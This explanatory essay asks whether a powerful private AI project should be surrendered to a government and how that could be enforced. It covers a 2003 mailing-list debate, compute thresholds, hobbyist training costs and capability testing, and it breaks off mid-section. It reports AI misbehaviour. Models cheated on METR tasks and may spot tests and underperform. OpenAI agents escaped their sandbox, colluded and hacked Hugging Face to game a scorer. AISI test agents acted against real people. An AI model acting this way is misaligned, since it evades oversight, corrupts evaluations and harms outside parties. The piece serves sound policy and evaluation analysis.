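# Should a powerful private AI project be surrendered to a democratic government, and how could the demand be enforced?

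## What would surrendering a private AI project mean, and where does the question come from?

A private AI project is one run by a person, group or company outside government. Surrendering it means yielding control to a government, which can range from accepting an order to stop to handing over the model, the machines and the know-how. The question arises when a project has produced, or seems to have produced, a system powerful enough to endanger other people. People argued about it on mailing lists in the early 2000s, long before any such system was in sight. It became a practical matter in 2026, when the United States made demands on an AI company.

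Private AI projects range from those run by hobbyists to those run by large companies. A hobbyist here means an individual or a small group using their own money and equipment, with a small cluster of computers at home. A large company has a data centre with thousands of specialised chips and its own power supply, as well as a large staff, investors and lawyers. A government knows how to contact the company, but it probably doesn't know that the hobbyist's project exists.

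### What there is to hand over

A trained model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. To train a language model, a computer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Each multiplication or addition counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation). People usually measure a model's size by its number of weights and the scale of its training by the total FLOP used. That total is easy to confuse with a rate, the number of operations a machine can do in a second. A machine that can do 10^15 operations a second (a million billion) does about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day at full speed.

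Besides the weights, a project consists of the code that trains and runs the model, the data it learned from, the chips, and the people who know how the parts fit together. Chips are physical objects that an official can count and carry away, leaving the owner without them. Weights are a file, which can be copied. At the common size of two bytes each, 40 billion weights take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick and in the memory of a single H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Developers of open-weight models intend this and let anyone download, run and modify them.

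A government that confiscates the weights may leave the builder with a second copy, and no search of the premises can prove that none exists. Copying also helps the government, which can take a copy without depriving the builder of anything. Nobody can confiscate know-how, so a team that has lost its weights, code and machines can start again wherever it finds new machines.

### The steps of surrender

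Surrender comes in degrees. In rough order of how much control the builder gives up, they are:

1. Reporting. The builder tells the government that the project exists and what it appears able to do. This costs a well-known company little, while the hobbyist gives up the obscurity that was his main protection.
2. Inspection. Officials, or experts whom they appoint, examine the machines, the records and the model, either on a visit or by staying on the premises.
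3. A halt. The builder stops training the model, running it, or both. Everything stays where it is.
4. A block on release. The builder keeps a finished model but may not publish the weights or let customers use it.
5. Government custody of the weights. An agency takes a copy or, more ambitiously, the only copy.
6. Government direction. The same people go on working, and officials decide what they train and for whom.
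7. Ownership. The government acquires the machines, the legal rights and, in the company's case, the company itself, which is nationalization. For the hobbyist this amounts to the loss of some computers and perhaps the offer of a job.

The order is not strict. A year's halt might hurt a company more than a block on one model, and a government can block a release without having inspected anything. But the steps after the fourth are harder to undo. A government can lift a halt or a block and leave the builder roughly where he was, apart from the lost time, but it cannot convincingly give back weights that its staff have had the chance to copy.

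A builder can take any of these steps voluntarily or in response to a demand, meaning a government's instruction to stop, admit inspectors, withhold a model or hand it over. A builder who volunteers a project chooses the moment and the recipient, and can try to attach conditions. If he is complying with a demand, he must ask whether the government had the right to make it. Companies will mostly face demands, while hobbyists will mostly face the choice of volunteering, because a government cannot make demands of a project it has not found. A hobbyist who reports his project voluntarily may promptly receive a demand, and by then he can no longer stay unknown.

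### The exchange of May 2003

An early and unusually concrete argument over this question took place in May 2003 on two mailing lists, SL4 and AGI, whose members discussed machine intelligence beyond the human level. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, opened it on 9 May. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit that hoped to build a safe superhuman AI itself, of ignoring politics. He argued that the largest AIs would belong to corporations, which would use them to pursue profit, and to governments, which would use them to pursue political and military power. In his view, only a public movement acting through elected government could force these owners to protect everyone else. Individual researchers worried him much less, because he expected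 the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion rather than on a researcher's $5,000 machine.

His target was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length text by the institute's research fellow, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001). It had argued that the most advanced projects would attract the best researchers, who were also the people most likely to make an AI safe, whereas a committee would enforce whichever guidelines sounded most plausible to it. A review board could do some good only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and that good had to outweigh the confusion it caused elsewhere. Yudkowsky also did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI if followed and that a court could check was being followed. He compared such a law to one requiring modular code, under which programmers who did not understand the idea would write code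 that only looked modular. He thought a ban would fail because growing computing power would bring AI within reach of disobedient states, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement".

Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered Hibbard within a day. He wrote that the main danger was somebody destroying the world by accident, since hardly anybody wants to do it on purpose. Given enough computing power, somebody could force an AI into existence without understanding it. He also expected the decisive system to improve itself suddenly, by rewriting its own design and getting better at doing so, leaving society no time to watch and adjust. He rejected the assumption that a government employee could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Even guidelines he wrote himself, he wrote, would not protect a project whose researchers lacked the understanding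 to have written them unaided.

Hibbard responded to doubts about officials' competence by saying that government employees already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. Later that month he added that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that it would be up to designers to satisfy the inspectors. He also responded to the worry that rules would slow those who obeyed them and let outlaws win. He argued that outlaws would be slower still, because they would have to hide their computers, experts and network traffic while the government spent far more than they could.

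The burden of proof is a good answer if the problem is ignorant officials, but it does not help if nobody can supply the proof, which was closer to what Yudkowsky believed. No design would then pass, and Hibbard's regulation would become the prohibition he thought technically impossible.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the lists, suggested that the two men's underlying disagreement was about how fast machine intelligence would advance, and Hibbard largely agreed. Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would rise sharply to very high levels. He conceded that regulation would come too late if the change happened too fast for the public to react.

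### The draft rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky asked for "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the odds if a government tried to enforce it. He said every advocate of AI regulation had so far failed this challenge. Three days later Hibbard produced a draft, but warned that he had no experience of law enforcement and that professionals would need to rework it.

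The rule applied to any machine that could perform at least N operations a second and that learned, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time. Human happiness had to be the machine's only initial goal, and experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Hibbard wanted N to be high enough to leave out ordinary work such as weather forecasting, but low enough that machines below it could not be much more intelligent than humans. He guessed 10^15. Harmless learning systems above the threshold could apply for exemptions, subject to inspection, and disputes would go to court.

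Hibbard offered two versions of enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, but it would include private contractors and competing designs, as the Manhattan Project did. The milder version also allowed licensed private projects, with inspectors stationed in their design teams. In terms of the steps above, the strict version is close to government direction of the whole field, and the milder one is permanent inspection.

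Hibbard proposed finding the outlaws through controls on chips and through informers. Chips are everywhere but come from only a few factories, so the manufacturers could build a check into every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N. The chip would detect that it was working in a large cluster on a single closely connected problem, and would shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He borrowed this idea from a hardware-based copyright-enforcement scheme he opposed. Alternatively, the state could forbid open sale of the stronger chips and confine them to certified centres. Present-day proposals for controlling chips have much in common with these ideas. The police would also cultivate informers, because an ambitious project needs many experts, and experts take bribes, quarrel and report one another.

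Hibbard's use of informers suggests he had organisations in mind, since informers are hardly any use against one person who tells nobody. He admitted some sympathy for "garage-shop operations" but thought it overwhelmingly probable that machine intelligence would first appear in a large computing facility, such as one capable of 4 × 10^13 operations a second. He called the exceptions "wild cards" and said no plan could cover them all. They included a dictator who buys a million games consoles and a program that reaches human-level intelligence on 10^11 operations a second.

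Yudkowsky attacked the draft the same day, arguing that an AI that wanted to see happy faces could drug people or replace them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to behave well until it was strong enough to do so. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would understand happiness as people do over the long run, as a matter of family, freedom and useful work. But Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged that an AI built on this idea would alter people to make them easier to satisfy, though he still disputed the mannequin scenario. If Congress had enacted the draft in 2003, the law would have required a design that its author withdrew nine years later. That is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's doubts about officials who specify how to build an AI, but weaker evidence against the rest of the draft, because an inspector can count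 chips and order a halt without any theory of happiness.

The quarrel then turned to democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not tell how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the SIAI. Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the SIAI meant to build an AI and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone but a government enforce the AI's safe design? Yudkowsky had already given part of an answer in a message from 2002 or earlier, where he wrote that coercion would only make matters worse and that he was trying to be first.

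Yudkowsky has since reversed his view of coercion. In a March 2023 article, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes, he called for shutting down all large clusters and setting a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, to be lowered over time. This proposal is consistent with his view of officials, because they don't need to understand a design to enforce a ceiling.

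### How the number aged

By Yudkowsky's estimate, a single chip in March 2001 performed about a billion operations a second, so Hibbard's limit equaled the power of roughly a million chips. IBM had announced a machine of that power for 2005, but no existing computer reached the limit when Hibbard wrote. The large facility he gave as his example had a twenty-fifth of that power, and no hobbyist was close to the limit.

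A single H100 chip, which draws at most 700 watts, less than an electric kettle, now roughly reaches the limit. NVIDIA rates it at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications, and without it the rate is half as high, or 0.99 × 10^15. The comparison also depends on what counts as an operation. In the double-precision arithmetic used in scientific computing, NVIDIA rates the chip at 60 trillion a second, about a seventeenth of the limit but still more than the whole facility where Hibbard had suggested machine intelligence would likely first appear.

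Under the draft rule as written, a hobbyist with two such chips at home would need a licence or an exemption, and under the strict version could not lawfully build a general learning system on them. The company's data centre would exceed the limit many thousands of times. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Its capacity threshold is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, only sixteen times Hibbard's 2003 guess. A machine that fast would have outperformed every supercomputer in existence in 2003, but sixteen H100s now fit into two servers.

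## Can a hobbyist or a small group build a dangerous AI?

A hobbyist might own sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would not cover. He could do a lot with a capable model that somebody else had already trained, but training a leading model from scratch on those chips would take decades or centuries.

### Training from scratch

The length of a training run is roughly the total FLOP divided by the number of useful operations the chips perform each second. Chips run below their rated speed during training because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. The figures here are based on 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100, about 40% of its 16-bit rating. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations per second, or about 2 × 10^23 in a year.

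OpenAI has not published the compute used to train GPT-4, its leading model of March 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the table rounds down. Epoch is confident in its figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model of December 2024, but labels its figure for xAI's Grok 4 speculative.

| Training run | FLOP | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
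|---|---|---|---|
| Round number for comparison | 10^24 | 5 years | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 16 years | 10 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 99 years | 58 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 years | 4 years |

Companies avoid a four-year wait by using more chips. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At the assumed speed, one of these data centres could train Grok 4 in 48 days.

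The assumption about speed hardly matters for the hobbyist. If he got twice as much out of each chip, training GPT-4 would still take him 50 years. The table also leaves out failures and trial runs. A company makes many trial runs before the main one, and the hobbyist would have to do his on the same sixteen chips.

A small group with money could rent chips instead. GPT-4's training comes to about 14 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at an assumed $2 each. A rich individual could pay that, but the cloud company would know who he was.

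### How far better algorithms lower the bar

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, through better model designs, data and training procedures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Epoch AI has since estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A tentative estimate from within the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group that drafted the treaty, is as high as sixtyfold a year, but it covers only the compute needed to catch up with a capability that somebody else has already reached.

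If the compute needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 fell twentyfold, to 10^24 FLOP, the training would take five years on the hobbyist's chips. The requirement would fall that far in 2.7 years if it shrank threefold a year, 1.7 years at sixfold and about nine months at sixtyfold. At the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the fall would take five years.

GPT-4 is about three and a half years old, so the time needed to match it today depends heavily on how fast the computing requirement has fallen. If it has fallen threefold every year since GPT-4's release, sixteen chips could now match the model in about two years. At sixfold a year, they would need about ten weeks. At sixtyfold, they would need half an hour. That is not believable, so the sixtyfold rate can at most describe the first rush to copy a new capability.

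Comparisons of individual models don't settle how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, scored 133 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-4's 126, with about a sixth of the compute. That fits a rate of threefold a year or somewhat more. Google's much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 120 in June 2024, 2 points below the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Taken at face value, that is a much faster rate. But Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so their scores may overstate their general ability.

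These rates also cover only training. Recent models reason at length before they answer, which shifts part of the cost from training to running them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this cost is falling too, with the price of reaching a given test score dropping five- to tenfold a year.

Companies also benefit from better algorithms, and they keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has recently grown fivefold a year. A hobbyist who stays at sixteen chips therefore falls further behind the leaders every year, even as older models come within his reach.

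If an AI is dangerous only when it is ahead of everyone else's defences, a hobbyist is not much of a threat. But an AI may become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into ordinary company networks, and a hobbyist would eventually reach that level. Training a model to match Grok 4 in one year on sixteen chips would require methods about 2,500 times as efficient as those of 2025. Reaching that efficiency would take about seven years if it tripled each year, or a little over four if it increased sixfold each year.

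### Pooling machines over the internet

Hobbyists could also combine their machines, but home internet connections are slow. In ordinary training, the chips share their corrections to the weights after every batch of text. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, over connections that upload 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years. Newer methods get around this by having each participant train a copy of the model alone for many steps, then send a compressed record of the changes.

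In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights in this way, on 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Participants worked alone for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model's weights, rounded to two bits each. This cut the traffic more than 146-fold. Strangers could join because a validator checked samples of their work to see whether it improved the model. Lidin and colleagues described the run as the largest of its kind to date. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated with the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

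Joining was open in principle, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, a newer and stronger NVIDIA chip than the H100. *Agora* (2026) describes a run on hardware closer to what a hobbyist might own. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The machines achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. By the same rule of thumb, the run took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A well-equipped hobbyist with sixteen H100s could do that in about 47 days, so the whole network was only slightly faster.

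Covenant-72B also provides a check on the efficiency estimates. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen sixfold a year, the training run used about five times as much as it needed to do so. Yet the model correctly answered only 67% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, about the same as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. GPT-4 scored 86.4% (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). The tests may not have been run under the same conditions, and training over the internet lowers quality somewhat. Still, a rate estimated from leading companies' models may be too optimistic for people without those companies' data and know-how.

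In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs spread across computers over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest company runs. The compute used in internet runs had been growing twentyfold a year, and would match the companies' in about five and a half years if both growth rates continued. Epoch thinks internet runs are unlikely to catch up this decade, and doubts that they can find enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second, enough for a training run of GPT-4's size in about 100 days but well short of what today's largest runs need. Epoch still expects internet training to limit the reach of rules that depend on training taking place in large data centres.

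Companies may also want to spread out training, because a single site may not be able to supply enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this and volunteer training as two ways developers could avoid using a single large data centre, which is easy to detect. But the sites in Epoch's example would still average about 800 megawatts each, while a volunteer's machine may be a home gaming computer.

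### Adapting a released model

A hobbyist needs none of this if a company publishes the weights of a capable model. He can download them, train the model a little further on examples of what he wants (fine-tuning), and connect it to tools such as a web browser. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the main training. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens to make it follow instructions. On sixteen H100s, this would take about twelve days, compared with more than two years for the main training.

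The available open-weight models are strong. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best ones had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag on each day by finding the last date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, allowing for statistical error. If the open model must score strictly higher than the earlier leader, the lag grows to six months. Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

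Some open models are too big for a home computer. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and just holding them at one byte each takes nine H100 chips. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. On a set of difficult science questions, a model from LG with 32 billion weights scored 74% in July 2025, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers may have tuned the small models to the tests.

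General test scores are weak evidence of danger, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on hacking specifically. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

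AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Before stalling, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. An attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks but complied when the testers asked again.

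The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models had made in April 2026. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

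A model that trails the leaders can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3, the leading open model in October 2026, as 6 to 7 months behind at hacking. That same month, Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The researchers were professionals, but a hobbyist could afford that price.

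A government can seize a hobbyist's machines and his fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model, but anyone else can still download the original. AISI points out that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. To keep a dangerous ability out of private hands, a government therefore has to make its demand of the developer before release.

### A few companies, or anyone?

Grogan argues that open models have already reached frontier performance and that the cost of training no longer protects the leading companies. If he were right, the danger would be about as widespread as suitable hardware, but the measured lags are evidence against him. He also cites DeepSeek-R1's reported training cost of under $6 million. But R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, and training V3 on the hobbyist's sixteen chips would have taken 16 years.

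The evidence suggests that new dangers will appear first at a few companies, but they may not stay there. With a lag of some months, a dangerous ability could reach hobbyists within a year of its first appearance if a company publishes a model that has it. Hobbyists' power therefore depends largely on what companies release.

A breakthrough by the hobbyist himself is harder to rule out, because the arithmetic is based on methods like today's. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a small fraction of what one H100 draws, so learning can be far more efficient. But to match Grok 4 in a year, he would have to find the whole 2,500-fold improvement on his own while testing his ideas only on small models. A hobbyist who believes he has done this is much more likely to be wrong than right. If he did find such a method and published it, companies could apply it with nearly 20,000 times as many chips.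 He would have a dangerous lead only as long as he kept the method secret and nobody else found it.

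## How could anyone tell whether a private project is as powerful as it appears?

A builder's claims are weak evidence of what a system can do. A hobbyist may mistake an ordinary program for a breakthrough, and a company has reasons to exaggerate its model's abilities to investors and understate them to regulators. Outsiders therefore rely on capability evaluations, in which a tester gives a model tasks with checkable results and counts how many it completes. Developers, non-profits and government institutes such as AISI and CAISI all run these tests. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but testing an unreleased one requires the builder's consent or a government order.

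### A simulated attack on a company

The 32-step exercise in which GLM-5.2 stalled is called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the simulated network and tries to take it over completely, processing up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

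Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and a model that succeeds one time in five will fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. An attacker who can make many attempts may need only one success.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's one clear failure was not finishing a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

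AISI then spent five months building a harder exercise, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Again there were no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. A misconfigured router also gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

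If a model passes The Last Ones, a government worried about attacks on weakly defended networks could act on that result without knowing what else the model can do. Clearing a project is harder because the government would have to establish that the model cannot do something, and a failed test shows only that the model didn't do it under the tester's conditions.

### Why a low score may hide ability

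The tester chooses the instructions, tools and amount of computing a model may use, and a poor choice lowers the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the computing matters by giving up to 12 models much larger computing budgets than usual on seven sets of tasks and letting them submit answers repeatedly.

On hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, but there were only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to one or two of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million also added about 12 points. Extra computing made almost no difference on a medical test, but on AISI's hacking puzzles all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million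 tokens. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a tester who keeps the budget fixed may underestimate each new generation by more.

The right budget for testing a model depends on who owns it. A low-budget test gives a fair idea of what a hobbyist could do with the model. But a company with a data centre can spend thousands of times as much on the same task, so a government that tests the company's model on a low budget may judge it safe when it is dangerous.

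A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. A model that can spot a test could fail it on purpose, though METR did not claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so. A builder who wants to escape a demand could also train his model to do badly on the kinds of tasks that inspectors use. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

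### When the tasks run out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

With GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate depended on what METR did about cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

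| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. It is so high because METR had no data on several of the longer tasks after excluding the cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

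I is tempting to call the lowest figure the honest one, since the model did not do the work it was supposed to do.

But finding a way around the rules is itself a skill that a government worried about break-ins should care about. The highest figure has the opposite fault, because a model that finds the answer to a long task without doing the work has not shown that it could do the work.

METR instead relied on test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also cautioned readers against treating its work as formal oversight. OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

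Harder tasks help only until models can solve them. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported that Zero Energy was solved the first time AISI used it. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". When a model passes every time, it has shown at least the ability the test requires, but the test can't measure how much more it has.

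### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose there are 100,000 private projects and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A test catches 95% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

- Of the 100 dangerous projects, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 99,900 harmless projects, it flags 4,995.
- Of the 5,090 flagged projects, 95 are dangerous, or about 1.9%.

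These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody knows the real error rates, because measuring them would take a large set of projects already known to be dangerous or harmless.

A government that seized every flagged project would take about 53 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Inspection harms an innocent builder much less than seizure does, and it can serve as a second test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, about 27% of the projects flagged twice would be dangerous. A third such test would raise the figure to 87%, but the three tests together would miss 14 of the 100 dangerous projects.

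However, similar tests tend to be wrong in similar ways. If a builder has tuned a model to one set of hacking puzzles, it will probably score misleadingly high on another. Inspectors should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as the number of chips and the training records. For example, a hobbyist who claims to have trained a rival to Grok 4 from scratch by known methods cannot be telling the truth if he has only sixteen H100s.

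A 2% chance of a very large disaster may justify an immediate halt while inspectors work, but it is a poor reason to seize the weights, because a seizure is much harder to undo than a halt. People may still dispute the evidence after an order goes out, as they did with the 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

A project that fails the same test is much more likely to be dangerous if it belongs to a leading company. If 1 in 5 frontier projects were dangerous, 83% of those that failed would be dangerous, as would about 1.3% of those that passed. A company that had passed would be nearly as likely to have a dangerous project as a hobbyist who had failed, so it makes sense to inspect the largest companies routinely, whatever their scores.

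### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A developer with a large staff can also misjudge its own system. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. It ran them as agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human help. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

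The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to a Reuters account in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, OpenAI realised that its system was responsible only after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs that weekend. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

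OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could get passing marks on tasks that were often impossible. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, an ability that a tester would miss by scoring each agent separately.

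The investigators had six days on the premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them. Government inspectors at a large company would face the same problem. A hobbyist's records would be easier to read, but he has no security team, so his system's escape might go unnoticed until it harmed someone.

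A government that demands to examine a private project needs a safe place to do it, because testing a dangerous model carries risks for governments too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents that AISI was testing exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

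### Proving a capability without giving it away

An inventor whose system really is powerful may want to convince people of it, to gain credit or to bargain with a government, but a demonstration could attract thieves. In *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, feared that companies, armies and governments would try to steal the invention, and might restrict the inventor's freedom in order to keep him quiet or make him help them. He proposed a way to prove that the system exists while keeping its design secret.

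He took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but doesn't learn what colour either one is.

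Yampolskiy combined this with the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. His "SuperCAPTCHA" uses problems that only a human-level intelligence could solve, and too many of them for all of humanity to finish in time. In his example, the inventor's system has two minutes to describe 100 billion images. Human graders then check a random sample. If a tenth of the descriptions were bad, a sample of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing no bad ones.

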